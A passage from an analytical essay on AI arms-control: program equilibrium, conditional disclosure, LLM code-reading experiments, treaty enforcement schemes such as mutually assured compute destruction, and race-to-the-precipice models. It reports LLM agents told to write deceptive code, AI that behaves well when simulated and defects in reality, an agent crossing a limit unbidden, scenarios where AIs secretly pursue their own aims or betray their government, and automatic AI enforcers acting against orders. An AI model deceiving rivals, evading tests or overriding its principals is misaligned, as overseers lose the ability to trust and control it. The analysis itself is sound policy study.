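4. The programs find this proof and cooperate.

A program that always defects can't exploit FairBot, because no sound proof system can prove that the program cooperates. An unlimited search for proofs might never finish, but Critch (2016) showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that FairBots still cooperate with each other if they search only for proofs up to some sufficiently large length. In the blog post *osgt is weird*, Critch calls this result "super weird" and warns that interactions between programs that read each other can be very counterintuitive. A government could therefore misjudge what a rival's program would do, even with its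 complete code.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, though defecting would earn it 5 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, that defects in this case. If a state bound its agents to restraint whatever its rival did, the rival could exploit it in the same way, so the state would do better to make the restraint conditional on the rival's behavior.

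### Running the other side's program

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a simpler fix, a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise, it simulates how the rival's program would play against it and copies its move. He compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

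If A and B both use this program, A's simulates B's, which simulates A's, and so on until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. Every program further up the chain copies that move, so both sides cooperate with certainty. Without the *ε*, the chain would never end.

If *ε* is too large, though, cheating pays. A rival that always defects gets 5 with probability *ε* and 1 otherwise, so deterring it requires

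5*ε* + (1 − *ε*) ≤ 3, which gives *ε* ≤ 1/2.

A rival can do better by defecting only occasionally. Suppose its program defects at random with a small probability *d* each time it runs. Defecting against a cooperator earns 2 extra points, so it gains about 2*d* on average. But the simulated copy also defects with probability *d*, and Oesterheld's program copies that defection unless it has already cooperated outright, which costs the rival 3 points. Deterrence now requires

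2*d* ≤ 3(1 − *ε*)*d*, which gives *ε* ≤ 1/3.

At that limit, defecting more often doesn't help the rival either. With *ε* at 0.4, below 1/2 but above 1/3, a rival that defects one time in six averages about 3.02, slightly more than it would get by cooperating.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a single limit of 2/3 because it sets the reward for successful cheating at 4 instead of 5, which makes both calculations give the same result. If the reward is 6, occasional defection gains 3*d* and loses 3(1 − *ε*)*d*, so no *ε* above zero deters it. A larger reward for cheating can therefore make simulation fail, while exact matching and FairBot still work because neither would cooperate with a program that might defect.

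A very small *ε* leaves little to exploit but makes the chain of simulations longer. On average, the chain contains 1/*ε* program runs.

| *ε* | Average payoff to a rival that always defects | Average number of program runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 10% | 1.40 | 10 |
| 1% | 1.04 | 100 |

The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* names long run times as a weakness of this method. Running a short script a hundred times costs almost nothing, but running a large AI system a hundred times on a treaty question might be expensive. Adding a third state makes the problem much worse, because each program then has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more.

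Oesterheld's note proves that FairBot, a slightly modified PrudentBot and the simulating program all cooperate with one another if *ε* is small enough. Rivals would therefore not have to agree on the same method or use the same program text. None of these programs cooperates with the exact-matching program.

### When each side hides its strength

In the examples so far, both sides know the payoffs. Rivals often don't, partly because states hide their strength, which was Fearon's other explanation for war. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends program equilibrium to this case, using an example of two countries disputing territory.

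For example, suppose the territory is worth 1 and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. B would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and A thinks there is a 25% chance that it is strong. B will accept no less than 0.6 if it is strong, but will settle for 0.2 if it is weak. A gets 0.65 on average by offering 0.2, and only 0.4 by offering 0.6. A therefore offers 0.2, and they fight if B is strong.

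B could admit inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. A would not risk a surprise attack if it had to guess, but it would attack once it knew. A would raise its offer only to 0.6, which is what a strong B already expects from war. Inspections would therefore gain B nothing and expose it to attack, so B refuses them and the war happens.

Conditional disclosure changes this because B's program reveals the information only if A's program is already committed to leaving the weak point alone and accepting an agreed division, such as 0.7 for a strong B and 0.3 for A. War would give B 0.6 and A 0.2. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with such programs, rivals can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could expect if the other punished it. These include all the efficient outcomes, in which nobody fights a wasteful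 war.

They also show how to build this from simulation. Their program can be exploited slightly, but with *ε* at 1%, no side can gain more than about 2% of the game's largest payoff by switching to another program. It works with three or more players because a shared random signal stops all the simulated programs at the same time.

Conditional disclosure eases the transparency-security trade-off by giving the secret to the rival's agent after binding that agent not to misuse it, whereas a sealed AI inspector keeps the secret from the rival. The binding has to last, because A can't unlearn the location of B's weak point. The proof also assumes that B can't lie about its army, so somebody still has to verify what B reveals.

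The code may reveal secrets. If B's negotiating program contains the true strength of its army, A can read it before promising anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules. Alternatively, copies of both agents could read each other's full code in a sealed box that releases only the agreed outputs and deletes everything if either copy tries to send out more. This resembles the trusted model environment described earlier, with two negotiators inside instead of one inspector. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that neither institutions nor AI systems currently have the transparency and commitment ability that the theory requires.

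### Experiments with language models

In tournaments between human-written programs, it has been easy to misread a rival's code. Oesterheld told Filan about a tournament around 2014 in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. As he remembered it, the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

Language models can read code more thoroughly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for all ten rounds against a player that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when comments and telltale class names were removed, and 84% when nearly all the names in the code were replaced with random strings. Models did worse on strategies that used randomness.

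An error rate of 12 to 16% is high when a state's security depends on the promise. The test was also easier than checking a treaty would be, because the programs averaged 76 lines and were written to play the game rather than to fool a reader. Newer models would probably read code better, but they could also write more deceptive code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, write programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game against each other. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player, which lowers that player's score. Each match lasted ten stages, and at each stage the agents could study their opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive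 where that helped.

Cooperative, selfish and deceptive agents all generally scored best against cooperative agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the selfish and deceptive agents' exploitation of cooperative ones as "moderate", based on average payoffs rather than how often each side cooperated. Only the deceptive agents often wrote code mainly to mislead, and they did not substantially outscore their opponents.

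In a simulation where the more successful types became more common, purely selfish agents took over completely in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. So readable code made cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma without guaranteeing it, and did not preserve it in the Coin Game.

These results are limited evidence about program equilibrium, because the programs analysed their opponent's code most at the first stage. After that they relied mainly on the history of play, and in the prisoner's dilemma they drifted towards simple versions of tit for tat, which also works without readable code. A single irreversible decision, such as whether to launch a secret training run, has no such history. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study in which transparent agents trained by trial and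 error failed to settle on cooperation.

### From programs to states

In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gave the example of a charity that publishes the code its AI uses to decide how much to give to other charities. This example is close to the theory because the program controls the money. A state's promise to limit AI work is harder to turn into code.

B has to know that A is running the published code and won't replace it later, which is as hard as certifying a deployed agent. Program games avoid this problem by assuming that the submitted program is the one that runs and that nobody can change it afterwards.

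The program also has to control everything A's promise covers. Software wired to a data centre's power supply can keep its chips idle, but it can't stop a ministry from using chips elsewhere. With the payoffs above, B would still do better to cooperate if the chance of such a bypass were below two thirds. At exactly two thirds, B's expected payoff from cooperating is 3 × 1/3 = 1, the same as when both defect. However, A would get 5 from an undetected bypass, so B has little reason to think the chance is low unless a search would probably find the other chips.

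The largest difficulty is that an advanced AI agent is a neural network. Even with access to its weights, nobody can read a promise in them as they could read "if identical, cooperate" in an ordinary program. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about a large network's output may be difficult or impossible. They therefore prefer simulation, which only requires running the rival's program.

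However, simulating A's agent requires a copy of it, which A will not want to hand over, so the simulation would have to run in a sealed environment. The agent must also be unable to tell that it is in a simulation, or it could cooperate there and defect in reality. DiGiovanni and Clifton prevent this by hiding from each program how deep it is in the chain of simulations. Hiding this from a language model would be much harder, because models already often recognise tests.

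A partial solution is to have the AI write or choose a short program that controls the promised action, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments. B could then check 50 lines of code and ignore the network that wrote them. This would suit a rule such as "release these chips for training only if the other side's meter shows more than the agreed power use", provided the meter is accurate. It wouldn't suit a rule about experiments "aimed at making the next model more capable", because applying that rule takes judgement, which the network would have to supply, so B would need to check the network after all.

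### Threats and the rush to commit first

An agent that can make a believable promise can also make a believable threat. Even the exact-matching program works by threatening to defect. Tennenholtz's second theorem shows that, in any game, programs can use such threats to sustain every feasible outcome that gives each player at least its "threat point", the most it can secure when the others try to minimize its payoff. In the game above, the threat point is 1 for each side, so programs can sustain very unequal bargains as well as the fair one.

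For example, A could publish a program that cooperates 40% of the time if B's program always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. If B gives in, it gets 1.2 on average and A gets 4.2. If B refuses, it gets at most 1, so B does better to give in once A is committed. But B could have made the same demand first. If both sides rush to make it, neither program always cooperates, so both defect and each side gets 1. In a real crisis, the threatened action could be a cyberattack instead of a broken training limit, and a bug could trigger a program that carries out its threat automatically.

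Committing first can also protect a state. If B has already published Oesterheld's simulating program with *ε* at 10%, A would get 1.4 by making its demand and 3 by cooperating, so it does better to drop the demand. This works only if B's program is in place before A commits, because once A has committed, B gets 1.2 by giving in and 0.9 by sticking to the program.

Another reply is that both sides could exchange hashes of their programs and then reveal the programs together, so that neither could write its own in response to the other's. This would restore the simultaneous choice that program games assume, but it couldn't stop a government from announcing a demand before the procedure began. Each side would also have to guess which bargain the other had in mind. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that rivals may face several efficient outcomes, each arguably fair, and can fail to cooperate because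 they aim for different ones.

The most practical protection is probably to limit what the committed programs control. If each program can only release or withhold the chips covered by the agreement, the worst it can threaten is to stop honouring the agreement. This limits the harm from extortion and software errors, but it also limits what the programs can promise to little more than the use of those chips.

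## Who punishes a violation, and should AI do it?

Proof of a violation matters only if a penalty follows while it can still hurt the violator. Shulman and Armstrong argued that once AI systems design their own successors, a lead of a few months could amount to many generations of technology, so they feared that sanctions might come too late to work.

The rival also has to be willing to act. The compliance condition assumed that a penalty always follows when a violator is caught in time. Suppose inspectors prove 80% of violations in time, but the rival carries out the penalty in only 30% of those cases. A violator then faces a 24% chance of being punished, just below the 25% that the earlier example required. Inspectors who proved every violation in time would raise this chance to only 30%, whereas a rival that punished 60% of proven violations would raise it to 48%.

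### Penalties and the violator's reply

| Penalty | Who acts | How fast | What the violator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the agreement and racing again | Any party, alone | At once, but catching up may take months or years | Keep the lead it gained by cheating |
| Withholding chips or shared benefits | Governments that control chip factories, or a joint body | New deliveries stop within days, but installed chips keep running | Stockpile beforehand, smuggle, or make its own chips |
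| Sabotage | A rival's hackers or armed forces | Hours, if they have prepared | Copy its models elsewhere, defend its sites, retaliate |
| Enforcement by a state with a decisive lead in AI | The leading state | As fast as its lead allows | Very little by then, so it may race or strike earlier |

Either side can end the agreement without anyone else's consent, so the threat to do so is credible. The size of the penalty depends on how long the agreement would otherwise have lasted. In the earlier example, cheating gained 10 and the penalty was 30. Suppose the 30 is ten years of benefits worth 3 a year. If both sides expect the deal to collapse within two years, the violator loses only 6, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 25% to 62.5%. Short-lived deals are a realistic worry. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Introducing Plan A* that the 2015 nuclear deal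 with Iran "barely made it two years".

Withholding chips is possible because few companies design and make them. It would hurt smaller countries more than the United States or China, which have their own chip factories. It also takes effect slowly, since a violator can finish its project on the chips it already has.

Sabotage requires no agreement. Under a proposed form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would respond to any rival's bid for sole dominance in AI by disabling its project. They could covertly corrupt a training run or, at the extreme, bomb a data centre. Advocates think that sabotage is relatively easy and that the threat of it already restrains the leading powers. But covert sabotage is an awkward penalty, because a violator that mistakes it for a software fault won't know it has been punished. Open sabotage would avoid that confusion but could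 start a war.

A dominant state could enforce the agreement without this contest of attack and retaliation, but nobody could then penalise that state. Shulman and Armstrong themselves warn that one nation might make its monopoly on such AI permanent, possibly creating a lasting totalitarian regime.

### Data centres as hostages

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, contains a much more detailed plan for enforcement. The nonprofit calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. It centres on a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026) between the United States and China, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments would jointly control the supply of AI chips and audit each other's data centres. They would hold back software progress while the world's computing power kept growing.

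That growth makes a breakdown more dangerous every year. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates the effect from the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Under the plan, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033, so an explosion that would have taken a year takes 1/25 of that, or about two weeks. Another hundredfold increase by 2040 cuts that to about 14 hours. Nobody can test the fivefold estimate yet, but even a much smaller effect would leave little time to organise a penalty.

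The proposed answer is mutually assured compute destruction. Thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes it as a version of MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction). The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and its chips would run only while China kept sending them encrypted "continue" messages. China's data centres would be in Canada and depend on American messages in the same way. If either side detected a breach, it would stop the messages and destroy the other's data centres. Because the data centres would be in third countries, neither side would have to bomb the other's homeland.

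Forethought supports the basic logic of slowing down but doubts that this penalty would work. A violator could copy its models and research elsewhere before its data centres were bombed. It could also disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips and fly in troops to guard the buildings, so Forethought suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from its own data centres. If a third AI power, such as Europe, caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

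Forethought's main concern is that the side harmed by a violation would decide not to punish it. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation. Here the same fear would protect the violator. If the US broke the agreement, China would know that destroying American data centres would lead to the destruction of its own. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could build new ones, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

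The penalty could even improve the violator's relative position. Under the plan, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power by 2040 and China has 20%. Each country also stores a reserve out of its rival's reach, in proportion to the computing power it owned before the deal, when the United States had 80% and China had 8%. If mutual destruction left only these reserves, China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much. China would have a reason to punish an American violation only if it feared an uncontrolled AI more than it feared losing the race. Success with intent alignment would weaken the fear of an uncontrolled AI and so make the penalty less believable.

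### What counts as a violation?

Radar can detect a missile launch. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, points out that the equivalent signal for AI would be a panel of experts agreeing that something dangerous was happening, and such experts are notorious for disagreeing. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban in both countries.

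According to the critique, a treaty should supply a procedure for settling such a dispute before anyone uses the switch. Governments could also misuse the switch: a state whose economy depended less on AI chips than its rival's might trigger mutual destruction to gain an advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that openness and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even without such a procedure, and that he would welcome a better design. That may be true once a deal exists, but few governments would sign one that gave a rival such power over their economy without knowing how the two sides would settle a dispute.

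### The case for an automatic penalty

Forethought suggests that, as computing power grows, governments could overcome hesitation by programming "highly reliable AI systems" to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. The response would take minutes instead of days. The threat would also be easier to believe because nobody could persuade the systems to let a violation pass. The exact-matching program in the prisoner's dilemma deters cheating for the same reason.

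An intent-aligned AI could not make that threat on its government's behalf. If China's system did what China's leaders wanted, it would stand down if they lost their nerve, and American leaders would know this. For the threat to be credible, the system would have to enforce the treaty even against its government's orders, which would make it a treaty-following agent with control of weapons.

Whether to accept the risk of a mistaken attack depends on the stakes. Let *q* be the probability that a detected violation is real, *H* the harm of penalising an innocent party and *D* the harm of letting a real violation continue. If the penalty would stop a real violation, it does more good than harm on average when

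*q* > *H*/(*H* + *D*).

With *D* at 50 and destruction costing an innocent party 100, the alarm must be at least 67% likely to be right to justify destruction. A short suspension that costs 1 is justified at about 2%. In the earlier monitoring example, only 15% of flags were correct, which would justify suspending work but not destruction. Anyone who thinks a missed violation could lead to human extinction will put *D* much higher. At 10,000, even destruction is justified when the alarm is 1% likely to be right. People who disagree about automatic penalties may therefore be disagreeing mostly about how dangerous AI is.

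The formula leaves out retaliation. If A's system destroyed B's data centres by mistake, B's system would detect an unprovoked attack and destroy A's data centres. A third country could start this exchange by forging evidence. An automatic penalty would also treat an accident like a deliberate breach. An AI agent can cross a limit without being ordered to, as one of OpenAI's did in September, and a human judge could take that into account.

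### When the enforcer is an AI

In both endings of AI 2027, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, American and Chinese AI systems help design a treaty that a jointly built AI enforces. In the ending where the race continues, both countries' systems secretly have their own aims. The joint AI they build shares those aims and keeps the peace between the two states while it needs people, but later kills people. In the other ending, American developers slow down long enough to make their AI controllable. China's AI is still misaligned but cooperates with the American side in return for resources in distant space. The treaty holds and humanity survives, with a small group in control.

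These stories illustrate a problem that also arises when AI systems do the inspecting, though they are not evidence about what would happen. Governments that let their AI systems design the enforcer have to trust those systems. In the happier ending, the agreement is peaceful partly because one of the negotiators has betrayed its government.

In the newer scenario, people keep the final decision for longer. In *Introducing Plan A*, AI systems would gain control over nuclear weapons only after researchers were very sure the systems were aligned, perhaps around 2040. Elected leaders would still run everyday policy, but the AI would refuse an unjustified order to launch. Governments might want Forethought's remedy, an automatic enforcer, years before anyone knew how to build one they could trust, because by Forethought's figures an intelligence explosion could take as little as two weeks by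 2033.

### Automatic pauses and human judgement

The two parts of mutually assured compute destruction differ in one important way. A rival that has withheld "continue" messages by mistake can send them again, but it can't undo the bombing of a data centre. An agreement could make the first response automatic and leave the second to people. A suspected violation at a declared data centre might then go through these steps:

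1. **Alarm.** An AI monitor detects traffic between chips that looks like a large undeclared training run. It sends the same signed report to both governments.
2. **Pause.** The messages to that group of chips stop automatically for 72 hours. The operator saves its work, and the rest of the data centre keeps running.
3. **Investigation.** Inspectors re-run the job on trusted hardware, and a sealed AI inspector reads the code. The accused side can offer evidence of a fault or an accident.
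4. **Judgement.** A joint body with some neutral members decides what happened. An accident leads to repairs and closer monitoring, and a deliberate breach to a loss of chips or shared benefits.
5. **Last resort.** Only national leaders can end the agreement or order the destruction of data centres.

False alarms would waste little computing. If there were 20 a year and each idled 5% of a country's chips for three days, the country would lose about 0.8% of its annual computing. The pause would also make the judges' decision much less urgent, because a run that could otherwise finish in 14 hours can't continue while its chips are idle.

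The two sides would find it hard to agree on what should happen by default after 72 hours. If the chips restarted unless the joint body voted to extend the pause, the accused side's members could stall until time ran out. If the chips stayed off until the body voted to restart them, the other side could hold up honest work by raising repeated alarms. One compromise would be to restart the chips by default but let inspectors watch the suspect job, and to make a side that raised too many false alarms pay for the lost computing. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties would still have to trust the evidence standards and the bodies that resolve disputes.

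An automatic pause would not stop hidden chips, because they don't need messages from anyone to keep running. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the other 1.5%. If so, a joint body would have time to judge evidence of a hidden site, although a large improvement in algorithms could shorten that time without anyone noticing.

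Governments could also slow the danger down to give people time to respond. Forethought leans towards halting the growth of computing power and letting software improve gradually, which would prevent the build-up that makes a two-week or 14-hour explosion possible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and would restrict both the scale of training and the research itself. Forethought's approach has two drawbacks. Software advances leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and AI that improves through more computing may be easier to keep safe. But the approach lets governments wait to add data centres until they find a fast and reliable penalty, so they don't risk having to persuade owners to tear them down.

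## Does knowing a rival's capabilities make a race safer?

An inspector that reads a laboratory's code and training records to check whether it kept the rules will also learn how capable its AI is. Fearon's account of war suggests that the inspector should tell the laboratory's rivals, because hidden strength is one of the two reasons he gives for rivals failing to reach a settlement. But in some models of technology races, two rivals who learn that they are nearly level give up more safety than they would have without knowing.

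### A race in which safety costs speed

Several of these models extend the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and makes a single choice of safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so each unit of safety reduces its progress by one unit. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

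A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's.

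Suppose there are two teams that know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader sets its safety at *s*, the laggard can overtake only by setting its own below *s* − *Δ*, so overtaking is worth at most *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard therefore holds back as long as

*s* − *Δ* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it sets its safety at *Δ*/*e*, capped at 1. The laggard keeps its safety just low enough that it would win if the leader became any more careful.

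With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With *e* = 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If the leader instead chose a safety level of 0.5 in this second case, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.3 and do better than the 0.25 it would get by losing. Two tied teams take no precautions, and a lead at least as large as *e* allows complete safety.

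### When ignorance is safer

Armstrong and colleagues then averaged the risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability *μ* | Enmity *e* | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
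| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The surprising result is that a race is always safest when no competitor knows any capabilities, including its own. But an inspector can't remove a state's knowledge of its own capabilities, so the last two columns matter more for an agreement. Between those columns, learning about the rival raises the risk in two rows, lowers it in one and makes no difference in the fourth.

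An example with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1 shows why both are possible. A team that knows only its own capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c*/2. If the two capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8, the leader chooses 0.95, and the chance of disaster is 5%. If the teams learn each other's capabilities, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1, and the chance rises to 90%. But with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.1, learning them lowers the chance from 40% to zero, because the leader finds out that it can be careful and still win.

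So secrecy is most dangerous when the winner is weak, which requires both teams to be weak, while openness is most dangerous when the teams are close in capability. As *μ* grows, pairs of weak teams become rare faster than pairs of close ones. With two teams, the risk eventually falls in proportion to 1/*μ*² under secrecy, but only 1/*μ* under openness. Armstrong and colleagues would therefore encourage sharing when capability differences and enmity are both small, and secrecy when either is large. They add that secrecy can undermine the trust that an agreement needs.

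Intent alignment affects the model through *μ*. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, read a higher *μ* as meaning that a team sacrifices a smaller share of its score to be safe. On that reading, alignment research that reduced this sacrifice would lower the risk with or without openness. At high enmity, it would also make openness look worse by comparison. In the table, openness adds about a quarter to the risk when *μ* is 2 and nearly triples it when *μ* is 4. If safety didn't slow teams down at all, nobody would cut it, and knowing a rival's capability would do no harm. The teams would still care who won, but the model doesn't count losing the race as a disaster.

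### When luck decides who wins

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, thought this too strong an assumption about research, where a weaker team can get lucky. They kept the same payoffs and information conditions for two states, but gave state A a chance of winning equal to

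1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)),

where the lead is A's score minus B's, and *m* is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the race becomes Armstrong's.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness about capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in decisive races. In their main simulation, with *μ* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, the two are equally risky at *m* = 6. Below that, the states are safer if each knows the other's capability.

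Two equally capable states that know they are equal show what has changed. If one cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by *m*/4 for each unit cut. Winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it, so the benefit is *mes*/4 per unit. The cost is 1/2 per unit, because it would have won half the time anyway and is now less safe when it does. The two balance when

*s* = 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1.

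With *e* = 1, tied states choose complete safety as long as *m* is 2 or less. They choose a safety level of 0.5 when *m* is 4 and only 0.1 when *m* is 20. A known tie, the most dangerous situation in Armstrong's model, is therefore harmless when luck matters enough. Under private knowledge, the danger comes mostly from weak states that expect to be well behind. Making luck slightly more important hardly changes their chances of winning, so they raise their safety more slowly than tied states do.

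The stage of the research therefore matters. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and they spent far more to speed it up. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race that became more decisive as it matured. If so, openness would help early and do harm near the end.

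Nobody has a good way to measure *m* for AI. Governments' beliefs about *m* matter more than its true value. A government that thinks a lead of a few months will settle everything will behave as if *m* were very high. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about language models could increase the risk for this reason.

### Missiles, satellites and a hidden bomb

They illustrate the model with four historical cases:

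| | Rivals far apart | Rivals close |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities hidden** | Long-range missiles in the 1950s: high risk | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk |
| **Capabilities known** | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk | Space race: high risk |

In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about mass-producing intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. In 1961, it discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4, while the United States had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. That is doubtful because, by their figures, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after learning the truth. The Soviet Union also did not want to disclose its weakness, because it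 hoped the bluff would win concessions.

The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 fits the model better. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but once the Soviet lead was public and looked small, the United States launched its first satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and didn't set off a race, because its rivals didn't know how far it had got. This case is awkward to use as an argument for secrecy, since arms agreements are meant to prevent hidden bombs.

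All four cases are illustrations chosen to fit the theory. They are also mostly about how fast states built things, and a state can hurry without giving up much safety.

### What a known lead does to a pause

Deciding on a moratorium is simpler than choosing a level of safety. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states each decide once whether to pause, which is completely safe, or to race, which brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins. The states have full information about each other, and both know the size of the lead, the advantage of winning, how much luck is involved, and the harm *C* from a catastrophe, measured against the value of a safe win.

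The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all race with about as much luck as Emery-Xu's model has at *m* = 10.

| Cost of catastrophe *C* | States level | One state leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2.5 | Both pausing and both racing are stable | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pausing and both racing are stable | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

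Racing is hardest to rule out when the states are level. Each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, but until *C* reaches about 9, each would race if it expected the other to race. A known lead of 0.2 removes this problem of trust because the leader no longer fears being overtaken. But it also gives the laggard more reason to break a pause. If both states pause, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning, and racing alone would raise this to 38%, whereas the leader could only go from 88% to 97%. The laggard keeps to a pause only if *C* is at least 3.6, compared with 1.6 when the states are level.

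Revealing a lead could therefore secure a pause between states that greatly fear losing control of AI, but break one between states that fear it less. Success with intent alignment would reduce this fear, making it more likely that revealing a lead would break a pause. Roussel and colleagues, citing Armstrong's result, conjecture that uncertainty about the lead would make a moratorium easier to sustain, but they leave this for future work. Their formulas suggest that the effect of uncertainty would depend on *C*.

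The models disagree most about distant laggards. In Armstrong's, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up because overtaking would require too much risk. In Roussel's, it may race alone, because its carelessness can cause a catastrophe only if it wins, which it seldom does. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deploying risky technology, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile waits until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

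Experimental evidence is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the claim in its title, but the result came from an exploratory analysis of a short, artificial race. The risks in the experiment were also to the individual player, whereas in the other models one side's carelessness can harm everybody.

### Proof of restraint instead of proof of strength

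*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Its main results concern the number of firms and their resources, not what firms know about who is ahead. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift towards speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

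In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win. The same account reports that if one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. On this view, a rival needs evidence of what a firm is doing about safety, but not an exact measure of how capable the firm's models are.

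Lower stakes would also make openness less dangerous. Bova and colleagues add a "windfall clause" to Armstrong's model that makes the winner give away a share *τ* of the prize. If every firm values the donations as much as its own success, enmity falls from *e* to (1 − *τ*)*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, giving away half the prize then doubles the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. Safety rises by less if the firms value the donations less.

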